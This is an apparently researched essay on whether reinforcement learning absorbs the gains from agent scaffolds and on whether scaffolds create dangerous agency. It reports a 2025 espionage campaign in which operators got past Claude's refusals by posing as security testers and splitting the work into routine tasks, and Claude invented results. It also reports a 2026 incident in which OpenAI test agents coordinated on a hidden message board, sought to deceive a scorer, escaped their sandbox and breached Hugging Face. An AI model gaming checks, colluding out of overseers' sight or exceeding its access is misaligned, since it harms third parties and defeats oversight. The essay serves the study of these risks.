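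The model attempted each question eight times. A method called GRPO then compared each run's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight runs succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful run gets a value of 1.73 and each failed run gets −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the text the model wrote in successful runs more likely and the text in failed runs less likely, without anyone having to mark which search or line of reasoning was good.

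When all eight runs fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would have a success in only 0.8% of groups of eight runs. This kind of training therefore works best on tasks the model can already do some of the time. A scaffold that raises the success rate early in training gives the model more successes to learn from, so some of the scaffold's benefit can end up in the weights.

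Training also fits the weights to the training conditions, including the number of turns allowed. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents lost much of their lead over the untrained models when both had fewer turns, and that on some tasks the untrained model did better. Varying the turn limit during training made the agents more robust.

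### How large the gains were in 2023 and 2024

A ten-point improvement on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point improvement on a trivia test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted such improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C scores p* with a scaffold, and a model without the scaffold would need computation C′ to reach p*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

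Prompting the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM to reason step by step improved its score on school mathematics problems by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger version took about nine times as much computation to train, and the gain from prompting was equivalent to at least that increase.

They could make such an estimate for one agent scaffold, LATS, which searches through possible actions, tests the code it writes and uses the results to decide what to try next. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training computation, which makes the gain from LATS equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation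 per problem, and that extra computation is needed every time the system is used.

They took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains also varied by task. Toolformer's gain was above 20 on factual and mathematical questions, but it didn't improve significantly at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. They found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they repeated the estimate with more recent models. They gave no figure for some agents, because a language model alone can't operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft, and extra training computation wouldn't change that.

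In March 2024, METR, formerly ARC Evals, compared the effects of training and scaffolding more directly. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as fixing a server or answering a question using the web.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's post-training | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | More tools, and the best-rated of eight proposed actions at each step | 38% ± 6 |

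OpenAI's post-training of the model, done after the main training run, added about three times as many points as METR's own improvements, whose effect was not statistically significant. Post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic one.

The comparison probably overstates the gains from post-training somewhat. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version, and it had chosen tasks likely to show differences between these particular agents. It also lacked full access to the model, so people with the weights might have gained more than eight points. Even METR's best scaffold relied on some training, because it used a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings to rate proposed actions.

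### A narrowing gap on SWE-bench Verified

If newer models have learned to do what scaffolds did for earlier ones, the choice of scaffold should matter less for them. Public scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Guo and colleagues collected, seem to fit this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a spread of about four.

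Some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%. A scaffold that doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) raises one model from 50% to 67% but another only from 90% to 95%. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), correct for this because doubling the odds adds 0.69 at any starting point. The spread in log-odds is about 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 0.24 for the two Opus models, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation. If the best scaffold had helped Opus as much as it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would have raised Opus's score from 73.2% to about 86%.

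These two spreads are weaker evidence than they look, because the models and scaffolds behind them don't match. The 73.2% is from Opus 4 and the 77.6% is from Opus 4.5. The 33.6% is labeled June 2024, which matches the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other scores may come from the improved version of October 2024. Without the 33.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range only from 49.0% to 53.6%, or 0.18 in log-odds, which is less than the spread for Opus. But Starace cites a score of 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with more elicitation effort, which would widen its spread again.

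Comparing the same two scaffolds across models is better. Guo and colleagues report scores for each of three Claude models in the bare loop of mini-swe-agent and in a version of SWE-agent with added tools.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
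| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 0.27 |

The advantage of the richer scaffold falls with each model, even when measured in log-odds. The trend is only suggestive, because each gap has a standard error of about 0.13 if the runs are independent, and some runs used different reasoning settings. Opus 4.5 also fits the trend, scoring 76.8% in mini-swe-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much larger scaffold.

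Later models in the bare loop have also outscored earlier models in elaborate scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score was 63.7%, in Anthropic's own scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% in mini-swe-agent. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in Anthropic's scaffold, and Opus 4.7 scored 82.0% in mini-swe-agent. A team that spent months building a scaffold for the older model could have got the same improvement by waiting for the newer one.

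The improvement may not all be in the weights, however. A developer can also run part of a scaffold on its own servers, where it looks to customers like part of the model. For example, the adapter that helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3 can keep a customer's code short while OpenAI's servers do the work. Running every model in mini-swe-agent removes differences in the customer's code, but not differences in what each provider's service does before it returns a reply.

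### Wide gaps on other benchmarks

Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, show no such narrowing. The table uses the lowest and highest scores that Guo and colleagues report for each model.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-swe-agent) | 49.6% (Codex) | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 0.68 |
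| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 1.02 |

The gaps for the three newer models are at least as large as GPT-5's. But people submit to this leaderboard to win, and a popular model attracts more attempts, which widens the range between its best and worst scores. Meta-Harness came out of an automated search over scaffold designs, and its makers used Terminal-Bench to show that the search worked. Meta-Harness also typically gave Opus 4.6 almost ten times as much text to read per task as Terminus 2 did, and it ran out of time on 8% of attempts, compared with 18% for Terminus 2.

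The gap also narrows here when the scaffolds are held fixed. GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex and 35.2% in Terminus 2, a difference of 0.59 in log-odds, while GPT-5.2 scored 62.9% and 54.0%, a difference of 0.37. The results on both benchmarks are consistent with a given scaffold losing its advantage as models improve, while developers keep building new scaffolds that help the new models. However, there are few matched pairs, and none came from a controlled experiment.

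Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, which would give the pair an advantage that outside developers couldn't copy. They say their data can't confirm this, although Claude Code did exceptionally well on one of their benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 did best in OpenAI's own scaffold, but Opus 4.6 did worst in Anthropic's and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in Google's. Any benefit these two models got from training in their developers' scaffolds was smaller than the advantage of using other scaffolds.

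Starace directly tested whether scaffold gains shrink in stronger models, and predicted beforehand that the three leading models would be less sensitive to the scaffold than the two weaker ones. On the easier GAIA questions, the leading models had smaller gaps than Claude Haiku 4.5. But on the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap once Starace excluded the runs lost to the software fault. Starace rejected the prediction and concluded that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

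The conclusion is fair, but the experiment ran with the models' built-in reasoning turned off, so it couldn't show how much of the scaffolds' planning the models had already learned to do in training. Repeating it with reasoning on would show whether Opus 4.7 still gains as much from the scaffolds.

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so. They think scaffolds may help expensive models more than cheap ones, and that companies will use more and more computation to improve scaffolds. This is a forecast, since they don't have enough data over time to measure whether scaffold gains have grown or shrunk.

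### Whether training adds abilities or exposes them

Calling a scaffold gain "absorbed" assumes that training added a new ability to the weights. But reinforcement learning, including the method described above, might only make a model do more often what it could already do. In that case, reinforcement learning and scaffolding would both elicit abilities that came from pretraining.

The best-known evidence for this is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025), which compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics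 benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

In one training run, the share of training problems that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Training had shifted the model's attempts toward approaches that usually worked and away from some that worked only occasionally. On a set of competition problems, the untrained model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

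Some of the untrained models' successes after many attempts could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems from a school mathematics set, the untrained model had produced at least one valid solution. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, gave a different result. A small model trained on long solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original model, however many attempts both were given. The extra ability came from DeepSeek-R1, much as a scaffold that contains a biologist's cutoffs gets its knowledge from the biologist.

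The study covers open models of at most 32 billion parameters, trained with far less reinforcement learning than a leading company can run. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would let the trained models pull ahead. They also suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, but their experiments included no such interaction.

Research on combining skills gives mixed results. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five small algebra problems, but only if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples it didn't improve at all, although it could solve each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on individual mathematical skills, but these did not reliably carry over to problems combining them. Accuracy was near zero in most cases where a problem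 needed a new strategy.

*Composition-RL* (2026) found a more encouraging result. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on problems made by joining two others raised its accuracy on problems made from three, from 40% to 69%. A scaffold can also combine steps from outside the model, by giving it one part at a time and passing each result to the next call. Such a scaffold would have helped the model when it knew the parts but couldn't chain them, and would help less once the model had learned to chain them itself.

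*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) says that the base model's limits largely remain after training. It attributes this to the model learning only from its own attempts, the vast number of possible actions, and the rarity of rewards. Under these conditions, all eight runs in a group tend to fail.

### Agents trained to recover from mistakes

Two replies to Yue and colleagues test agents that interact with an environment over several turns. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the original model answered 77 of 100 two-step questions correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and the model trained by reinforcement learning answered 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original had missed, but failed one that the original had solved. Training a model to imitate expert runs on the same questions lowered the number to 73.

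Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the trained agent solved only five new questions and lost one, which is too small a difference to show this. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without a tool, the agent gained three and lost three. An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the original model may already have been able to solve the five new questions. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, since reinforcement learning solved nine questions that imitation missed and missed only one that imitation solved.

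Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. On four agent benchmarks, the trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones as the number of attempts increased, the reverse of Yue and colleagues' result. To find out why, they put both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations partway through a task and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 47% of cases in a programming task and 43% in a game about crossing a frozen lake.

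The trained model did much better than the untrained one after a mistake. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the model's turn, the trained model chose the better next action in 67% of situations in the programming task and 66% in the game. It then completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the untrained model. The loop included no guidance on how to recover. Training had built into the weights some of the help that Reflexion had supplied from outside.

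This also suggests why the result differs from the one for single answers. The untrained model was already fairly likely to take each action the trained model took, but a long run requires many suitable actions in a row. Suppose a task has 20 decisions. A model that gets each one right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each right 90% of the time will complete it about once in eight. The first model often makes each correct decision, but eliciting the whole sequence by sampling alone would take an impractical number of attempts. For long tasks, making existing behaviour more reliable can therefore turn something merely computable in principle into an elicitable capability.

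A model that is good at recovering from mistakes still needs a scaffold that gives it enough turns to make a mistake, see the result and try again. This is why the model in Zhu and colleagues' study lost its lead under tight turn limits. Training of this kind reduces the value of a scaffold that prompts the model to reflect, but increases the value of the loop that gives it those turns.

### What training can and cannot replace

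Scaffold gains are most likely to shrink where the scaffold makes up for a skill the model lacks. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning adds little to a model that already reasons that way. The same probably holds for reminders to make a plan, fixed sequences of steps and requests to check the last action, because training can teach a model to follow such general advice without being told. Most of what a richer coding scaffold adds to mini-swe-agent is probably help of this kind, since mini-swe-agent already provides a command line.

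Other gains come from things that weights can't hold, such as test results for a file the model has never seen or notes from an earlier session. In the question about the film director, the second search depends on what the first one returns. If the model doesn't already know the answer, an agent limited to one search per attempt can't find it reliably, however many attempts it makes. Training could close some of the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 by teaching the model to take better notes, but the model would still need somewhere to keep them. Guo and colleagues therefore expect models to learn more short-range behaviour through training, while the scaffold continues to provide access, stored state and safety controls.

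Training may reduce the benefit of outside checking without eliminating it. If a model learns to check its own work and makes fewer mistakes, an outside checker has fewer to catch. But the six training methods that Yue and colleagues compared left much of the benefit of repeated attempts in place. On competition-style mathematics problems, the trained models' success rate with one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems the untrained model solved at least once in 256 attempts. A scaffold with a perfect verifier could have collected those extra correct answers, although some were probably guesses. Sampling and checking can therefore still help after training where a reliable verifier exists.

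Some gains may even grow as models become more skilled. Davidson and colleagues note that several enhancements worked only once models were large enough, and that the benefit of step-by-step prompting usually increased with size. A command line is far more useful to a model that can program than to one that can't. The average effect of scaffolds across benchmarks can therefore rise or fall, depending on whether they mostly give models advice or access to tools.

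Gundlach and colleagues say that elaborate scaffolds might become unnecessary if future models build the tools they need as they go, but they consider continued reliance on scaffolds more likely. Even a model that built its own tools would need a computer to run them and a place to save them.

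## Whether wrapping a model creates dangerous agency

Comparisons of scaffolds measure how well agents do assigned tasks, but the argument about danger concerns what a system does between human decisions. That argument began before language models could use tools, when the question was whether developers could avoid the danger by building AI that only gave advice.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Donors had asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, which worked on making sure that a future superhuman AI would have goals compatible with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who helped run GiveWell, objected that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but only displays them. The driver can ignore the route or change the settings and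 ask again.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two-step programs that share a first step: calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool then reports A, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out A. Most software keeps the two steps separate, and he thought a general AI probably could too. He saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because a misleading report would serve no aim in the tool's instructions.

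Some people told Karnofsky that a tool would have to act in order to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Others said somebody would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's theories about safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

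If an agent differs from a tool only in its second step, anyone who can run the first step can turn the tool into an agent by replacing the second. Willison's simple tool loop does this for a language model.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons, one of them economic. A person who has to approve each action slows the system down, and accounts for more of the delay as the software improves. Suppose a model takes two seconds to propose a command and a person takes eight seconds to approve it. An infinitely fast model would make the process only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the approval step would make it five times as fast.

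Checking also gets worse as people come to rely on the tool. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which programs to use can learn and infer more than one that takes what it is given. An agent can also limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

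The economic prediction has held up well, since AI companies now sell agents and offer modes that skip most approvals. The prediction about intelligence is harder to judge. Language models got much of their knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of text, without taking any actions. But that text describes people pursuing goals, and Gwern notes that GPT-3 could imitate agents convincingly after being trained only to predict. A model offered as a tool can therefore still have the behaviour of an agent in its weights.

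The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's advice can lead its user to turn it into an agent. If someone asks an AI for the best plan that uses the resources they control, those resources include the AI, and the best plan may well be to let it carry out the work. The person would still have to follow this advice, but it would often be good by the standard they had set.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, argues that models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants an agent. If so, the scaffold would matter less, because the drive would come from the weights.

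### How a loop makes an agent out of a predictor

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason from it). A conscious but completely paralysed person may be very intelligent and have clear preferences, but has no affordances. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three parts to pose a risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would prevent most such risks.

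"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes an AI with no goals, called Scientist AI, which would only estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The paper acknowledges that a user could turn it into an agent, even by accident. The user's software would ask what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question, and repeat. No single answer would express a preference, and Scientist AI would remember nothing between questions. But the whole system would pursue the goal, because the software would store it and keep acting on the answers.

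The same method works with a language model that has had no training beyond predicting text. According to Bengio and colleagues, such a model is not goal-directed, but a scaffold can put a goal into every prompt, and the model will then write what a person with that goal would plausibly write. To stop people from doing this with Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy estimate the chance that a question or answer leads to harm, and withholding the answer if the chance is too high. This works only if the developer controls access to the model, because someone with a copy of the weights could leave out the check.

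Seth Herd, who has spent about 20 years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, described the same change in 2023. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, he points out that a person using a chatbot holds the goal, judges each reply, and decides whether to rephrase the question or move on. A scaffold can do all of this with more prompts. It can also store records of earlier steps and retrieve the ones that match the current problem.

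Herd expected improvements in any of these additions to make the others more useful. Memory would bring the goal back into the context window when the model had drifted from it, and better control would help find the right memory. He thought such systems might become dangerous before any other kind of AI, though he didn't think adding these parts to the models of 2023 would be enough. He also saw a safety advantage, since a scaffolded model does much of its planning in English, which people can read.

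One of his premises, that a language model alone can't stop to think before an important decision, no longer holds for models that reason at length before answering.

### Where the parts of agency come from

Bengio and colleagues' three parts are too broad to show what a scaffold contributes, because goal-directedness alone can involve the model, the software and the user. So the table uses narrower parts and separates the scaffold from permissions, which are the access and resources people grant.

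| Part of agency | Supplied by the weights | Supplied by the scaffold | Set by permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal held over time | Understanding the goal and keeping to it | Storing the goal and repeating it in each prompt | Who may set or change it |
| Choice of subgoals | Ideas for what to do next | A request for a plan, or a fixed list of steps | Which steps need approval |
| Persistence after failure | A tendency to try another way | A record of the failure and another call | How much time and money a run may use |
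| Access to the world | Skill in using tools and finding ways round limits | The tools | The accounts, files and networks within reach |
| Copies working together | Dividing work and writing useful messages | Starting the copies and passing messages | How many copies may run, and what they share |

An agent's ability to keep a goal from one session to the next depends most on the scaffold's memory. Its subgoals come mainly from the weights if the scaffold is a loop that lets the model decide what to do next, but mainly from the programmer if the scaffold has fixed steps.

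Persistence used to come mainly from scaffolds such as Reflexion, which Weng (2023) covers in a survey of early agents, but some of it now comes from training. The scaffold still controls whether the model is called again, so even a model with a strong tendency to keep trying can do nothing after its last call.

Permissions determine what an agent can access at first, but a skilled model may be able to extend that access. For example, an agent that can read a file containing a password can use it to open whatever the password unlocks, even if nobody intended that. The number of copies that can run depends on permissions and money, while their ability to communicate usually depends on the scaffold.

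### AutoGPT

In 2023, AutoGPT became the first widely known attempt to combine most of these parts around a general language model. According to Herd, the user entered one or more goals, and the program prompted GPT-4 to break them into subgoals. Each subgoal led to an action, such as searching the web, summarising a page or writing code. The program then called the model again to judge whether the subgoal had been met, and either tried again or moved on to the next one. To give the model a memory, the program searched text files from earlier steps for passages similar to the current situation and pasted them into the prompt.

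Herd had no doubt that AutoGPT was an agent, because it pursued goals and made its own subgoals. But it was a poor agent that often got stuck in loops, lost track of its main goal and wrote faulty code. A commenter on Herd's earlier post, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, had tried AutoGPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, and reported that both wandered off course even when writing a series of blog posts from a list. The investment firm Sequoia Capital judged with hindsight, in *“Goldilocks” Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, that AutoGPT was too general and unconstrained to do useful things reliably.

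AutoGPT shows that a scaffold can add agency without adding skill. GPT-4 was no better at writing code inside it, but the system took many more steps without a person choosing them. AutoGPT's failures are weaker evidence that GPT-4 could not have been a good agent. METR later found that AutoGPT did noticeably worse than a basic scaffold with the same model, so some of the failures came from the scaffold.

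### Weak agents and harm at scale

People who play down the danger can point to AutoGPT, which could lose track of why it had opened a web page. A system that unreliable is unlikely to take over anything, however ambitious the goal in its prompt. Errors compound over the steps of a long task, so letting a weak model run for a week mostly leads to more failures. On this view, a scaffold adds danger only to the extent that the model can use it well, and safety work should concentrate on the model.

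The reply is that someone doing harm may need only a few successes among many cheap attempts. Suppose an operation against one target takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the attacker tries N targets. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, an attempt on one target succeeds about 12% of the time, but an attacker who tries 30 targets has a 98% chance of at least one success. If the operation takes 50 steps, that chance falls to 14% with 30 targets but is over 99% with 1,000. At 100 steps, it is less than 3% even with 1,000 targets.

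So scale can make up for weak skill when the operation is short and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm, as in fraud or searches for badly protected computers. Scale helps much less with harm that requires a long chain of correct steps. The formula also leaves out defenders, who may notice early failures and warn others. And an attack that fails because the model lacks necessary knowledge will probably fail everywhere, so treating attempts as independent probably overstates the chance that one succeeds.

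Attacking many targets doesn't require agency in the model, either. A program could work through a list of targets and call the model once for each. The person who wrote the list would have chosen the goal and all the subgoals, but nobody would need to approve the individual attacks.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators had built software around Claude Code that divided each operation into small tasks, gave them to copies of Claude and passed on the results. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each operation.

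People set the goal, chose the targets and provided the orchestration, while Claude supplied the skill for the individual tasks and made many of the smaller decisions within them. Most of the hacking tools were standard ones that anyone could download. A group with trained hackers could presumably have done the same things by hand, so it gained mainly speed and volume.

The orchestration also weakened a restraint trained into the weights. Claude normally refuses to help with break-ins, but the operators told it that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and the individual tasks looked routine. The whole system pursued espionage over many days, although that goal need not have appeared in any prompt Claude received. Testing whether the model refuses an openly stated goal would not have covered this arrangement.

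The model's weaknesses also limited the campaign. Anthropic said that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented results, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Both sides of the argument can cite this case. The scaffold let a commercial coding assistant do most of the work of an espionage team, but the work was only as reliable as the model, and people were still needed at the important points. The estimate of Claude's share of the work is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't account for how difficult each action was.

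### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Nobody built the orchestration in the second case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

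METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how this happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Unnoticed faults in the benchmark made some of their tasks impossible. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found traces of other agents on an internal server that all the agents used to install software. One agent set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined the attack.

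Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce each task's required answer. They didn't submit these answers, because they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. They then spent days looking for a way to deceive that check, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR found that information about the scorer seemed to matter more to the agents than the answers did, though Fortune (2026) describes them as looking for the answers, which was the early understanding. METR believes that OpenAI had never switched on the check.

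The agents divided the work much as a company might. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. For example, an agent could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after it had submitted its answer and stopped running. An agent working alone could not have received that information.

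METR concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. It is cautious about how much the cooperation helped overall, since the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer and may have distracted one another. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts.

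### What training and software each contributed

OpenAI set the goal of solving the benchmark tasks, and the models chose to attack Hugging Face as a means to it. No person or line in the scaffold ordered the attack. The agents often recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* mentions an agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined in.

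The model's persistence probably came largely from training. OpenAI calls the model behind most of the attack the "highly-persistent internal model", and it concluded from the incident that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. But the surrounding software let the model keep working for days. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why the runs ended.

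The history of the message board is the best evidence on training. OpenAI reports that in May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't reach a file left a note on the shared server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same login for the server, so this required no hacking. In early July, after agents had taken over the server and their heavy use had made it unavailable, OpenAI took it offline and restricted what agents could do with its replacement. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents running the internal model found a new way to leave messages.

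That model was trained while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned that other agents were likely to be there and that messages could help. But the agents might also have rediscovered the method, since they faced the same obstacle with the same shared server. And an agent that came across the board in July had hundreds of messages about cheating in its context window, which could have led it to join in without any special training. Researchers could test this by putting a version of the model from before May into the July environment and seeing whether it also built a board.

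Nobody has published such an experiment. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, and its staff could not run the internal model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR is asking for investigations that try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs.

Permissions and missing controls played a clearer part. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got it by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the shared server. They then used login details that other people had accidentally left exposed online. OpenAI says its product guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but METR did not check this claim.

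People also had chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run and a message board, and decided that the run didn't have to stop.

### Adding agency without skill

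Karnofsky's two steps imply that a scaffold can add agency without adding skill, because replacing "report" with "execute" leaves the calculation unchanged. The danger of that added agency depends on how skilled the model already is. GPT-4 in AutoGPT's loop would almost certainly not have found the unknown flaws that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet, even with the same server and the same number of copies. OpenAI's internal model also would not have reached Hugging Face if it had answered each question once, with no tools to act on the answer.

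Removing agency is harder than adding it. OpenAI tried to remove an affordance by cutting off the internet, which on Bengio and colleagues' account should have been enough to prevent most of the danger, but the models were skilled enough to restore access. Removing one part of agency protects people only if the models can't use the other parts to get it back. Bengio and colleagues seem to allow for this, since their design restricts both goals and affordances for redundancy.

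Agency and skill are also harder to separate when many copies work together. The weights of the 1,200 agents stayed the same throughout the attack, but if METR is right that the group did things no single agent could have done, letting the copies communicate made the system more skilled as well as more active. A test that ran one agent at a time would have missed that ability, even with a good scaffold and a generous budget.

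## What each view implies for rules that attach to the model

Lawmakers have to set testing requirements for developers before anyone knows which scaffolds people will build. Most of the rules now in force for advanced AI apply to the model, so they work best if scaffolds add little that a good test of the model would miss.

### Where EU law separates models from systems

The European Union's AI Act has different rules for models and for systems. According to the European Commission, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act doesn't define agents, but an agent will typically count as a system that contains a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules apply to it.

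The system-level rules depend mainly on what a system is for. Systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring or law enforcement can count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight, and a substantial modification can require a new assessment. The Act also bans some practices outright, including harmful manipulation. But it imposes no duties for most systems (about 85% of them, according to an estimate from when the Commission was preparing its proposal). Working unsupervised all night on a company's servers doesn't by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

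Much of this system-level regime has also been delayed. An amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The model-level rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since then.

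Companies may try to draw the line between model and system where it suits them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, which developed a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, Clearview answered that its algorithm and its database were separate components, which would make the algorithm a neutral model. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because privacy laws differ. Still, a company that sells a model and leaves the agent loop to its customers could make a similar argument.

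### Which models the rules cover

The main thresholds count floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs during training.

| Rule | Trigger | What counts toward it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, images or video (indicative) | Training |
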